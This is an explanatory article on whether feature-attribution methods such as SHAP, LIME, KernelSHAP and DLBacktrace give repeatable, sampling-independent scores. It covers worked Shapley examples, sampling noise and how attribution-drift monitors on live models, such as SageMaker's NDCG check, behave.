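# Determinism and independence from sampling in explanation methods for live systems and training loops

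## What does it mean for an explanation to be deterministic and independent of sampling?

Explainable AI research tries to show why a machine learning model produced a particular output. A common explanation is a set of attribution scores, each measuring how much one input feature contributed to that output. The features might be a borrower's income and debts, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Lenders and hospitals use these scores to justify decisions. Some developers also want to feed them into automated systems, where a shift in the scores could trigger an alert on a live model or change how a model trains.

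A method is deterministic, or repeatable, if running it again on the same model and the same input returns the same scores. Several popular methods are not repeatable because they estimate their scores from random draws. A starting number, called the seed, determines these draws, so a new seed usually gives somewhat different scores. Other methods use no randomness but still need something besides the model and the input, such as reference data to compare the input against or a surrogate model, a second and usually simpler model that imitates the first.

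Two runs of an explanation method can give completely different main reasons for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that refuses a loan applicant with high confidence. One run of SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, names the credit amount, the applicant's existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant names three different ones: savings, checking account status and credit history.

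### A worked example

A model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, outputs 6 for the input (2, 3). There is no obvious way to divide that 6 between the inputs, but the Shapley value is one principled way to do it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players, and here the inputs are the players.

We need to define what it means for a feature to be absent, since the model cannot run with a value missing. The simplest convention is to give an absent feature its value from a baseline, a single reference input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes this convention alongside several others. Suppose the baseline is (1, 0), where the model's output is 0. We start there and switch the features to their real values one at a time.

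- If x₁ goes first, the input moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the output stays at 0. Switching x₂ then raises it to 6. The contributions are (0, 6).
- If x₂ goes first, the input moves to (1, 3) and the output rises to 3. Switching x₁ adds the remaining 3. The contributions are (3, 3).

The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, (1.5, 4.5). The scores add up to 6, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In general, as Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, write it,

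φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where P is the set of features that come before feature i in the order, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. (Subtracting the baseline output from v, as Merrick and Taly do, leaves the differences unchanged.)

Two features can be ordered in two ways, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. Grouping the orders that share the same subsets still leaves about a million subsets, each of which needs its own run of the model. General-purpose methods therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample.

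### What DLBacktrace's developers claim

DLBacktrace, an explanation method for neural networks from the company AryaXAI, is a form of relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs. In *DLBacktrace*, Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2025) claim that it has three advantages over other tools. First, it does not depend on a sample selection algorithm. It uses only the input being explained, so trends in another dataset cannot shift the scores. Second, it does not depend on a secondary white-box algorithm. The scores come from the network itself, so a second algorithm's settings and assumptions cannot shift them. Third, it is deterministic, meaning that repeated calculations on the same input give the same scores. From these advantages they conclude that the method can be used in live environments and training workflows,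 and elsewhere in the paper they call it ideal for both.

These claims are logically separate. The Shapley calculation above is repeatable, yet it depends on the choice of (1, 0) as baseline. A method that fits a surrogate to random samples will return identical scores on every run if the seed is fixed, but the scores still depend on the surrogate. So an explanation can be repeatable without having the other two properties. "Independence from sampling" also covers two things, the absence of random draws and the absence of a reference dataset. Sankarapu and colleagues criticise Shapley values for relying on a dataset, because the values depend heavily on which data the user selects.

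The claims that the method is deterministic and independent of sampling are better supported than the inference that it therefore suits live systems and training. The determinism claim rests on the design of the algorithm, which is a reasonable basis. The paper's benchmarks measure things like how scores respond to perturbed inputs and whether removing high-scoring pixels changes the prediction. None of them reruns a method on an unchanged input or involves a live monitor or a training loop. Fitness for live use also depends on speed, and the paper lists faster inference for real-time use as future work.

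### Noise around a target, and a change of target

Suppose a program estimates the Shapley values of the running example by drawing one order at random. It returns (0, 6) half the time and (3, 3) the other half. If it averages n random orders instead, the score for x₁ varies around 1.5. This variation, called sampling noise, has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n, which is 0.15 for a hundred orders and 0.015 for ten thousand. The target quantity is what the method would return with unlimited computation once its reference data and settings are fixed, which here is (1.5, 4.5).

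If we change the baseline from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and compute the scores exactly, with no random draws, one order gives (0, 6), the other gives (6, 0), and the average is (3, 3). The two features now tie, whereas before x₂ had three times the score of x₁. More computation won't recover the earlier scores, because the comparison has changed. Both pairs of scores are correct, but the first explains why the output at (2, 3) differs from the output at (1, 0), and the second explains why it differs from the output at (0, 0).

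The literature on Shapley methods makes the same division. Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by two independent choices: how the method removes a feature, which sets the target, and how it estimates the resulting values, which determines the noise. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) likewise treats the removal step as a significant influence on the scores, whether the method substitutes one fixed value or a distribution of values.

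Merrick and Taly show how much the targets of explanation methods can differ, using a toy hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, one formulation of SHAP attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, a feature the model ignores. The formulation behind KernelSHAP attributes 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting, while a third method, IME, attributes 0.50 and 0. They computed these values exactly, so none of the disagreement comes from sampling noise.

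Many methods replace the single baseline with a background dataset, a set of reference inputs, and average over it. In the running example, a background with the two rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) gives (2.25, 3.75). If a program picks new background rows at random on each run, whether the resulting variation is noise or a change in the target depends on what the user wanted. A user who wants scores relative to the whole training set can treat a hundred random rows as a rough estimate, which more rows will improve. But if the user regards those particular hundred rows as the reference, every draw sets a new target.

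Hwang and colleagues take the first view of random rows. They treat K-means backgrounds, which summarise the training data by cluster centres, as having a different target. In their results, K-means greatly reduced the variation between reruns. But when they explained a decision tree on a large credit dataset, 89% of the K-means explanations differed from the full-training-data reference on the top three features by more than their threshold, compared with 6% for random rows. A user who looked only at reruns would have picked K-means, even though it agreed less with the full data.

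### Properties that resemble repeatability

Robustness to small input changes is separate from repeatability. If the input moves from (2, 3) to (2.1, 3) and the baseline stays at (1, 0), the exact scores change only slightly, from (1.5, 4.5) to (1.65, 4.65). Another repeatable method's scores could jump between these two inputs, and the jump would be the same on every run.

Deterministic methods can also disagree with each other. At the input (2, 3), the input gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is (3, 2), so it ranks x₁ above x₂. The Shapley value with baseline (1, 0) ranks x₂ above x₁. Both results are repeatable, so rerunning the methods won't remove the disagreement, which arises because they measure different things.

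Explanations can also differ between retrained models. Training usually involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two training runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. A second model g(x₁, x₂) = 2·x₂ also outputs 6 at (2, 3) and 0 at (1, 0), but its Shapley values are (0, 6) instead of (1.5, 4.5). This change is correct because g ignores x₁. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends controlling and recording each source of training randomness separately, together with the software and hardware settings, but warns that even this does not remove every difference between machines.

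When scores change after a full rerun, an observer can't tell whether the change came from retraining the model or rerunning the explanation. Hwang and colleagues therefore varied the training seed and the explanation seed separately. Retraining generally changed the scores more on two small datasets, of 392 and 988 people, while rerunning the explanation changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000. The separation was imperfect because the explanation seed controlled the choice of background rows but not all of the randomness inside the estimator.

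### How evaluation frameworks define it

Papers use different terms for determinism in explanations. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) calls a method "stable" if it gives the same explanation for the same input, and suggests measuring this by the variance over repeated runs. It uses "consistent" for similar explanations of similar inputs and for comparable explanations across models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022), whose list of twelve quality criteria has become a common reference point, uses "consistency" to mean that identical inputs should have identical explanations. It describes this in practice as the extent to which the method is deterministic. But its criterion also includes implementation invariance, which means that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations, at least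 from methods that see only inputs and outputs.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) narrows the term again, defining consistency as the same explanation for the same model and input. It rejects the requirement that different models share an explanation, since they can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. This definition is better for monitoring and training, where the scores should reflect real changes in the model.

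They also found that few authors explicitly consider consistency. They assembled 41 groups of metrics from 362 publications. Two groups directly address consistency, compared with 18 for fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that so few groups address consistency because it is fairly straightforward to quantify.

It may be less straightforward than that. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, turn the criterion into a formula:

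repeatability(x, u) = (1/M) · Σₘ sim(u, uᵐ)

Here u is the set of scores for input x, the uᵐ are the scores from M runs with different seeds, and sim measures similarity and equals 1 for a perfect match. In the running example with one random order per run, the cosine similarity of (0, 6) and (3, 3) is 0.71. If half the reruns match the original and half do not, repeatability is about 0.85, which seems high given that the runs disagree on whether x₁ matters at all.

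Whether a method appears consistent across runs can depend on the choice of sim. On a wine-quality dataset with eleven features, Schiller and colleagues found that LIME and a sampled version of SHAP scored about 0.95 to 0.96 by cosine similarity, which compares the overall direction of two sets of scores. By Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features, they scored between 0.005 and 0.13, so the rankings from different runs were close to unrelated. The likely reason is that these methods spread their scores almost evenly across the features, and nearly equal, all-positive scores have a high cosine similarity whatever their order. The entropy of the scores was about 2.36 to 2.38, compared with 2.40 for a perfectly even spread over eleven features.

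These figures do not apply directly to ordinary attribution scores, because the experiment explained the model's uncertainty. It used the variance of scores over random variations of the network, so even methods with no random draws of their own fell short of 1. But Hwang and colleagues found a similar split for ordinary SHAP scores. On their large credit dataset, the numerical distance between reruns practically never passed their threshold, while the top-three lists passed theirs in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how background rows were chosen. Readers therefore need to know whether a claim that a method is repeatable concerns the numbers or the ranking.

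### What common methods depend on

The table below covers the input gradient and seven other methods or families.

- Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a baseline and the input.
- SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.
- LIME fits a simple model around one input.
- KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model, and TreeSHAP calculates them for models built from decision trees.
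- Relevance propagation includes DLBacktrace.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of them active at once.

An explanation method that uses no random draws can still be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues classify both versions of TreeSHAP as free of variance, but only the interventional version as also free of bias.

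| Method | Random draws | Reference data | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | No | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | No, in the standard form | One baseline | No |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |
| LIME | Yes | Usually, to fill in altered features | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Yes, unless it covers every subset | Baseline or background dataset | Yes, a weighted linear regression |
| TreeSHAP | No | Background dataset (interventional) or training counts stored in the trees (path-dependent) | No |
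| Relevance propagation | No | Usually none | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | In training, usually not in use | A training set of model activity | Yes, the autoencoder |

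## What goes wrong when a live monitor relies on scores that change between runs?

Companies monitor attribution scores on live models because the scores can change before anyone knows whether the model's predictions were right. A lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default. In the meantime, it can compare each feature's contribution to this week's decisions with its contribution on the training data, and investigate if the two differ. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe a case from October 2019 in which a Google engineer received an automatic alert that one feature had become less important to the predictions. The engineer worked on content recommendation models, which serve billions of users a day.

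The large cloud platforms offer this kind of monitoring as a product. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* explains how to set it up on Vertex AI, and Microsoft lists attribution drift among Azure Machine Learning's built-in signals.

If the scores vary from run to run, an alert might reflect a change in the data or only new random draws. How much this matters depends mostly on whether the monitor averages over many cases or judges one case at a time.

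### What the scores can reveal

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated a live deployment with the records of 147,000 hospital procedures. Their model used 2,185 features, including the procedure's type and location, to predict how long each procedure would take. They trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical bug in a data pipeline. The swap didn't visibly change the model's overall error, but a plot of the SHAP score for room 6 over time changed sharply where the swap began.

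The plots also exposed two problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. A temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records caused a brief spike in the error associated with general anaesthesia. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, gradually went from reducing the model's error to increasing it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the related procedures took.

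This is good evidence that attribution scores can locate a fault that an overall average hides, but not that they can warn of one before outcomes arrive. Lundberg and colleagues explained the model's error rather than its prediction, and computing the error requires knowing how long the procedure really took. A hospital has that information the same day, whereas a lender has to wait longer to learn whether a loan is repaid. Their scores also had no sampling noise, because they used TreeExplainer, their implementation of TreeSHAP, which computes the scores exactly. They estimated that general-purpose methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise explanations for another of their datasets, which covered 10,745 patient visits.

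*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to monitor a model without outcomes. An operator computes Shapley values for held-out data from the training period and for the new data, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of scores apart. The test statistic is the classifier's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. An AUC near 0.5 means the model is using its features in the same way as before.

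One of their experiments shows why monitoring SHAP scores can work better than monitoring the inputs. They drew 50,000 pairs of independent inputs and another 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2. Each input alone had the same distribution in both sets, so a standard statistical test on the individual inputs found no significant difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). When they applied the test to the SHAP scores, again computed with TreeSHAP, of a tree model that predicted the product of the two inputs, the p-values fell below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) places such checks between making a prediction and acting on it, when computing accuracy is often impossible.

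### Does a change in the scores mean a loss of performance?

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, object that it is unclear when attribution monitoring reliably signals a drop in performance. An example from Mougan and colleagues supports this. Their model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges swap. Measured against the training average, the typical score of x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and that of x₂ falls from 0 to −1, while the distribution of predictions stays the same. If outcomes still follow the sum, the model is as accurate as before, and an alert triggered by the changed scores would be a false alarm.

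A monitor can also miss a real decline in a model's performance. A recession might make the same kinds of borrower more likely to default. If the applications look the same as before, an unchanged model will return the same predictions with the same scores, and the monitor will raise no alarm as losses grow. Mougan and colleagues cite theorems showing that predicting degradation without outcomes is impossible in general, and they don't claim to get around them.

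Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether the scores move before a model's guarantee fails. Their models classify graphs (networks of nodes and edges) and output a set of labels that should contain the true one 90% of the time. When they changed the incoming graphs in four gradual ways, the scores began to move a median of 8 to 14.5 time steps before this guarantee failed, but they gave no warning when the change was sudden.

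They explain the lead by redundancy in the model. If a model can recognise a class from either of two patterns and the first starts to disappear, the scores shift to the second straight away, while the predictions hold up until the second disappears too. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 18 had a good fallback, and their median lead was between 14 and 29 steps across three kinds of gradual change. For the other 12, the scores typically moved 3.5 steps *after* the guarantee had failed. When the background of the graphs became denser, however, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the main attribution signal gave no warning in any of them, although a second signal, which tracked the spread of the scores, did detect the change.

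Exact scores can still be a poor guide to whether a model has got worse. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) excluded LIME from their monitoring framework because they could not have told whether a changed explanation came from random perturbation or from drift. They used TreeSHAP instead because it is stable, so they could attribute any change in the explanations to the data. They then disturbed the data. On a synthetic dataset, the model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 while the top five features kept the same order. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, strong drift in age and race raised the false positive rate for the protected group from 38% to 70%, yet age was not among the top five features before or after. On a dataset about crime in different communities, the AUC fell by only one point, but two of the top three features changed places.

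### How Amazon's monitor works

Amazon's SageMaker platform has one of the better documented attribution monitors. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) report that Amazon added it in December 2020 in response to customer requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, has since closed the service to new customers. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features.

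1. The operator runs a reference job on known data. In the example from AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production*, KernelSHAP explains each row by comparing it with a single baseline, the mean of the test data. It queries the model on synthetic rows that mix real and baseline values, with a budget of 100 samples.
2. The job combines the scores for all rows into one score per feature. The example uses the mean of the absolute values. The operator can also choose the median or the mean of the squares.
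3. SageMaker captures the live inputs and repeats the calculation on them, in batches as short as an hour.
4. The monitor ranks the features by their live scores and compares this ranking with the reference ranking.
5. If the agreement is below 0.90, the monitor logs a violation. As AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains, the log entry does not name a feature, because the check covers all of them at once.

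The measure of agreement, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), divides one sum by another:

NDCG = DCG / iDCG, with DCG = Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) and iDCG = Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here a(f) is the score of feature f in the reference data, f₁, f₂, … are the features in their reference order, and f′₁, f′₂, … are the same features in their live order. The logarithm gives the top positions more weight. An unchanged order gives 1.

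Suppose four features A, B, C and D have reference scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Then iDCG is 0.40/1 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/2.322 = 0.732. If A and B swap places in the live data, the first two terms become 0.30/1 + 0.40/1.585 and the sum falls to 0.695.

| Live order | DCG | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.732 | 1.00 | No |
| B, A, C, D | 0.695 | 0.95 | No |
| C, A, B, D | 0.645 | 0.88 | Yes |
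| D, C, B, A | 0.548 | 0.75 | Yes |

So the monitor does not flag a change in the leading feature, at least when the top scores are this close, unless the third feature moves to first place. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a hypothetical college admissions model in which completely reversing the order of three features gives 0.69.

Swaps between nearly tied features barely lower NDCG. When the features in positions i and i + 1 trade places, DCG falls by the difference between their reference scores multiplied by (1/log₂(i + 1) − 1/log₂(i + 2)), a factor that is 0.37 for the top two positions and smaller further down. If A and B had scores of 0.35 and 0.34, with 0.21 and 0.10 below them, swapping them would give an NDCG of 0.995. Sampling noise is most likely to reorder features that are nearly tied, so with this design much of the noise has little effect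 on NDCG.

However, the formula uses only the order of the live scores. If A's live score rose to 0.94 and the others fell to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the model would be relying almost entirely on A, but NDCG would still be exactly 1.

Nigenda and colleagues evaluate retraining schedules, the overhead of capturing data and the detection of bias drift, but not how often the attribution alerts are correct. Their alerts for model-quality metrics allow for the metric's standard deviation, but the attribution alert compares one number with 0.90 without any such margin.

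### Which noise survives averaging

AWS's *Configure Parameters to Monitor Attribution Drift* includes settings for the reference rows, number of samples and aggregation method, but not for a seed, so an operator should assume that each job uses new random draws. Whether new draws affect the monitor depends on how it combines the scores.

Attribution scores usually have a sign, which shows whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Suppose a feature's true score is zero on every row and KernelSHAP's error on each row is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If we average the signed scores over N rows, positive and negative errors cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is σ/√N. With σ = 0.3 and N = 10,000, that is 0.003.

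Absolute scores can't cancel, because none of them is negative. The mean absolute value of a normal error is

E|X| = σ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

so this feature, which contributes nothing, gets a score of about 0.24 however many rows we add. This score is also highly repeatable. If we reran the whole job on the same 10,000 rows with new random draws, it would typically move by only about 0.002. An operator who checked the monitor by running it twice would see almost perfect agreement on a number that consists entirely of noise.

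If the reference job and the live job use the same number of samples, their scores are inflated by roughly the same amount and the comparison is still fair. If the operator leaves the number blank, AWS sets it from the count of features, so it should stay constant. The comparison can become unfair when someone runs the reference job with many samples, then uses fewer for the hourly jobs to save money. With a hundred times fewer samples, the noise is about ten times larger.

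A hypothetical model has ten features. One has a score of 0.20 on every row. Another has a score of 2 on 4% of rows and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.08. The other eight have no effect. The table gives the expected mean absolute scores over many rows if the noise is the same for every feature.

| Feature | No noise | Reference job (σ = 0.03) | Live job (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
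| Rare but strong | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Each unused feature | 0 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The noise raises the rare feature's score more than the steady one's, because the rare feature's true score is zero on 96% of rows. The top two features swap places, NDCG is about 0.89, and the monitor raises an alert although neither the data nor the model has changed. This case is extreme because the per-row noise is larger than most of the true scores. With smaller mismatches, NDCG will often stay above the 0.90 line. The operator can easily check for this problem by running the live settings on the reference data. If NDCG is below 1 in that test, the difference comes from the settings and the random draws, since the data are identical.

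If the noise is the same size for every feature, averaging the squared scores adds σ² to each feature, which shifts all the scores but can't reorder them. Taking the median of the signed scores causes almost no inflation, but a feature that raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half could score near zero however important it is.

Even if the explanation method is fully deterministic, a monitor's average scores vary by chance because they depend on which cases arrive. If a service handles only twenty loan applications in an hour, the average scores will differ from the previous hour's simply because different people applied. The remedy is to wait for more cases or to put error bars on the averages.

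### Decisions about single cases

Averaging over many cases does not help when a decision concerns only one. A bank may need to tell a refused applicant the main reason for the decision. A fraud system may raise an alert if one feature dominates a payment's score. After an incident, investigators may want to replay the explanation that an operator saw at the time.

Suppose an applicant's two most important features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single run will put them in the wrong order, and so give the wrong main reason, 36% of the time. Sixteen times as many samples would reduce this to about 8%. In a monthly report that averages signed scores over 10,000 similar applicants, the chance of a wrong order is practically zero. Measured rates of such changes depend heavily on the model and the reference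 data. In an extreme case, the loan applicant's top three reasons changed completely between two runs.

Fixed thresholds create a related problem. If a rule raises an alert when a feature's score exceeds 0.50, and a case's true score is 0.45, the same noise gives each run a 31% chance of raising a false alert. If the system checks the case five times with fresh draws, the chance of at least one false alert is 84%. A company that dislikes the stated reason for a decision could also rerun the explanation until it gets a more convenient one.

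A fixed seed prevents this kind of rerunning, as long as nobody can choose the seed after seeing the result. For explanations that SageMaker returns live with individual predictions, AWS makes the seed optional and tells users to set it if they want a deterministic SHAP result. AWS also warns on the same settings page that the number of samples affects how long each request takes. Extra samples matter most for live explanations of single cases, where there is the least time to draw them.

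To replay an explanation that relies on sampling, an organisation has to keep the model version, the input, the reference data, the number of samples and the seed. Storing only the original scores is easier and shows what the operator saw, but it doesn't let an outside auditor recompute the explanation. A deterministic method that uses only the model and the input makes recomputation simpler because there is less to keep. This seems to be the strongest practical argument for using such methods in live systems, and it applies to single cases much more than to averages.

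### Every monitor needs a reference period

Even when a method like DLBacktrace produces scores without reference data, a monitor needs reference data to decide whether those scores are unusual. SageMaker compares live scores with those from the reference job. Mougan and colleagues' method needs held-out data from the training period. Szandala and Raczkowski use a reference window with known outcomes, partly to train the model and the explainer and partly to calibrate the alarm.

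Even when a monitor's results are repeatable, whether it raises an alert can depend on which periods it compares. A shop's sales model, for example, may rely on different features in December than in June. A monitor that compares December with June will then raise an alert every year, while one that compares December with the previous December may not.

A monitor can also create false drift through the way it compares scores. Szandala and Raczkowski shuffled the node labels in their graphs, which doesn't change the graphs' structure. A simple monitor that tracked each edge by its label then registered a 69% loss in the key edges' importance on synthetic graphs and an 83% loss on real networks. When they instead grouped edges by their position in the graph's structure, the shuffling had no effect. More samples or a fixed seed for the explanation would not have helped, because the error came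 from matching the wrong edges.

Sankarapu and colleagues also rely on past data in their two suggestions for checking a live model's outputs with DLBacktrace, neither of which they test. The first is to compare the relevance at a node in the network with its earlier distribution for correct and incorrect predictions, which requires a record of past cases with known outcomes. The second is to derive another prediction from the relevance scores inside the network, using either similar cases or a simple regression, and check the model's output against it. This would bring back the kind of secondary algorithm that they see as an advantage to avoid. The relevance scores would still be the same on every run, but whether the system accepted a decision would depend on the past cases and on how the regression was fitted.

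## Why do LIME and KernelSHAP give different answers on each run?

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model being explained on many altered copies of one input, then fit a linear model to the outputs and use its coefficients as scores. There are usually far too many possible copies to try them all, so both methods choose some at random. A different choice gives a slightly different linear model, and so different scores.

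### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The standard LIME software explains one row of a table in six steps.

1. Simplify the features. By default, the software sorts each number into one of four bins, so an age of 43 might become "between 37 and 48".
2. Draw perturbed inputs at random, often 5,000 of them, using the spread of each feature in the training data.
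3. Run the model on each perturbed input z to get its output f(z).
4. Give each perturbed input a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real input x. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Keep only the K most important features. One common way is LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
6. Fit a linear surrogate g that minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², and report its coefficients as the scores. By default, a ridge penalty also shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

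Only the second step is random. The bins, the kernel width, K and the penalty are settings that help determine the target quantity. However, the fifth step can turn a little noise into a visible change. If two features are nearly tied for the last place in the explanation, a slightly different set of draws can replace one with the other.

LIME's settings can affect its explanations more than random sampling does. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built a dataset with eight features and six regions, with three features determining the label in each region. They ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, it mostly selected the features that separate the regions and missed the ones that mattered locally. When they drew the perturbed inputs for one such point from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, LIME found the right three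 features. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found that the default ridge penalty can badly distort the coefficients when the kernel is narrow, because the weighted errors become tiny compared with the penalty.

The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), shows where the noise comes from. If u₁ and u₂ are the distances of a perturbed input from 2 and 3, the model's output is

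f = 6 + 3u₁ + 2u₂ + u₁u₂

A linear surrogate can reproduce everything except the last term. With unlimited draws spread evenly around the input, that term averages out and the coefficients are (3, 2), the same as the gradient. With a limited number of draws, it doesn't quite average out, so the coefficients vary between runs. If the draws have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and we leave out the weights, bins and penalty, each coefficient varies by about 0.17 with 100 draws and about 0.02 with 5,000. If the model were exactly linear, the last term would be absent and every run would return the same coefficients. LIME's sampling noise therefore depends on how much the model curves near the input as well as on the number of draws.

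### How KernelSHAP works

KernelSHAP also fits a linear surrogate, but it switches whole features between present and absent. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain, it looks for the scores φ that minimise

Σ μ(S)·[ v(∅) + Σᵢ φᵢ − v(S) ]²

where the outer sum runs over all subsets S of the features except the empty set and the full set, and the inner sum over the features in S. The scores must add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none. For d features, of which S contains s, the weight is

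μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s)·s·(d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. Subsets with almost no features or almost all of them get the most weight. With these particular weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

In the running example with baseline (1, 0), KernelSHAP has only two subsets to consider. The output is 0 with only x₁ present and 3 with only x₂ present. The subsets have equal weight, so KernelSHAP minimises (φ₁ − 0)² + (φ₂ − 3)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 6. The scores (0, 3) would fit perfectly, but their sum is 3 short of the required total. The best solution splits the missing 3 equally, which gives (1.5, 4.5), the Shapley values from before. This calculation covers every subset, so it involves no random draws.

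With d features, KernelSHAP must evaluate 2ᵈ − 2 subsets to avoid sampling. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) gives KernelSHAP's recommended budget as 2d + 2,048 subsets. That covers all 2,046 subsets for eleven features but not all 4,094 for twelve, so users with more than eleven features get a sample unless they raise the budget.

KernelSHAP does not draw the whole sample at random. Kelodjou and colleagues sort the subsets into layers. Layer 1 contains the subsets with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With fifteen features and a budget of 1,200, KernelSHAP takes all 30 subsets in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It then draws the other 960 at random from the 32,526 subsets in the remaining five layers, so two runs can differ in most of the subsets they use. (The value v(S) is often an average over background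 rows, and drawing these at random adds a separate source of variation.)

### How quickly the noise shrinks

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to average over random orders of the features. In the running example, a single order gives x₁ a score of either 0 or 3, both 1.5 away from the mean. Averaging over m independent orders divides the variance by m, so the standard error is 1.5/√m, or 0.15 at m = 100. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

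Covert and Lee found a similar pattern for KernelSHAP. They explained one prediction of a census income model 250 times and split the error into variance (the scatter between runs) and bias (the error that would remain after averaging many runs). Variance made up nearly all the error. They also derived a version of KernelSHAP that is provably unbiased and whose variance falls in proportion to 1/n for n sampled subsets. The original version is harder to analyse, but in their experiments it had much lower variance and almost no bias, so they recommend it.

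Choosing samples in pairs can reduce the noise without requiring more of them. In the running example, averaging one order with its reverse always gives exactly (1.5, 4.5), because one order gives x₁ a score of 0 and the other gives it 3. This averaging is exact for any model whose features interact only in pairs, but interactions among three or more features leave some noise. Covert and Lee apply the idea to KernelSHAP by drawing each subset together with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing is beneficial, and in one of its examples 256 samples gave very accurate estimates on average.

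### Early measurements

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, because it gives nearby points more weight. In later experiments, this robustness depended heavily on the model and the data.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using 1,000 perturbed inputs each time. Only three features made the top five in every run. In a set of 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the leading feature 61% of the time on average, but always agreed on which two features ranked highest. LIME was much less stable on a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 points in time). For the two patients tested, pairs of runs agreed on the leading input only 37% and 31% of the time.

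In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured how agreement between runs depends on the number of samples. They explained house-price predictions 200 times each and compared the feature rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. W was very low below about 200 samples, then rose quickly. Two hundred is far fewer than 5,000, but even 200 can be slow with a large model. For one image classifier, a limit of 20 seconds per explanation left time for only about 100 samples, and three runs highlighted noticeably different parts of a photograph of a dog.

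KernelSHAP's explanations also vary between runs. Kelodjou and colleagues used it three times with identical settings to explain one prediction of a model that classifies dry beans, and got three different lists of the four most relevant features.

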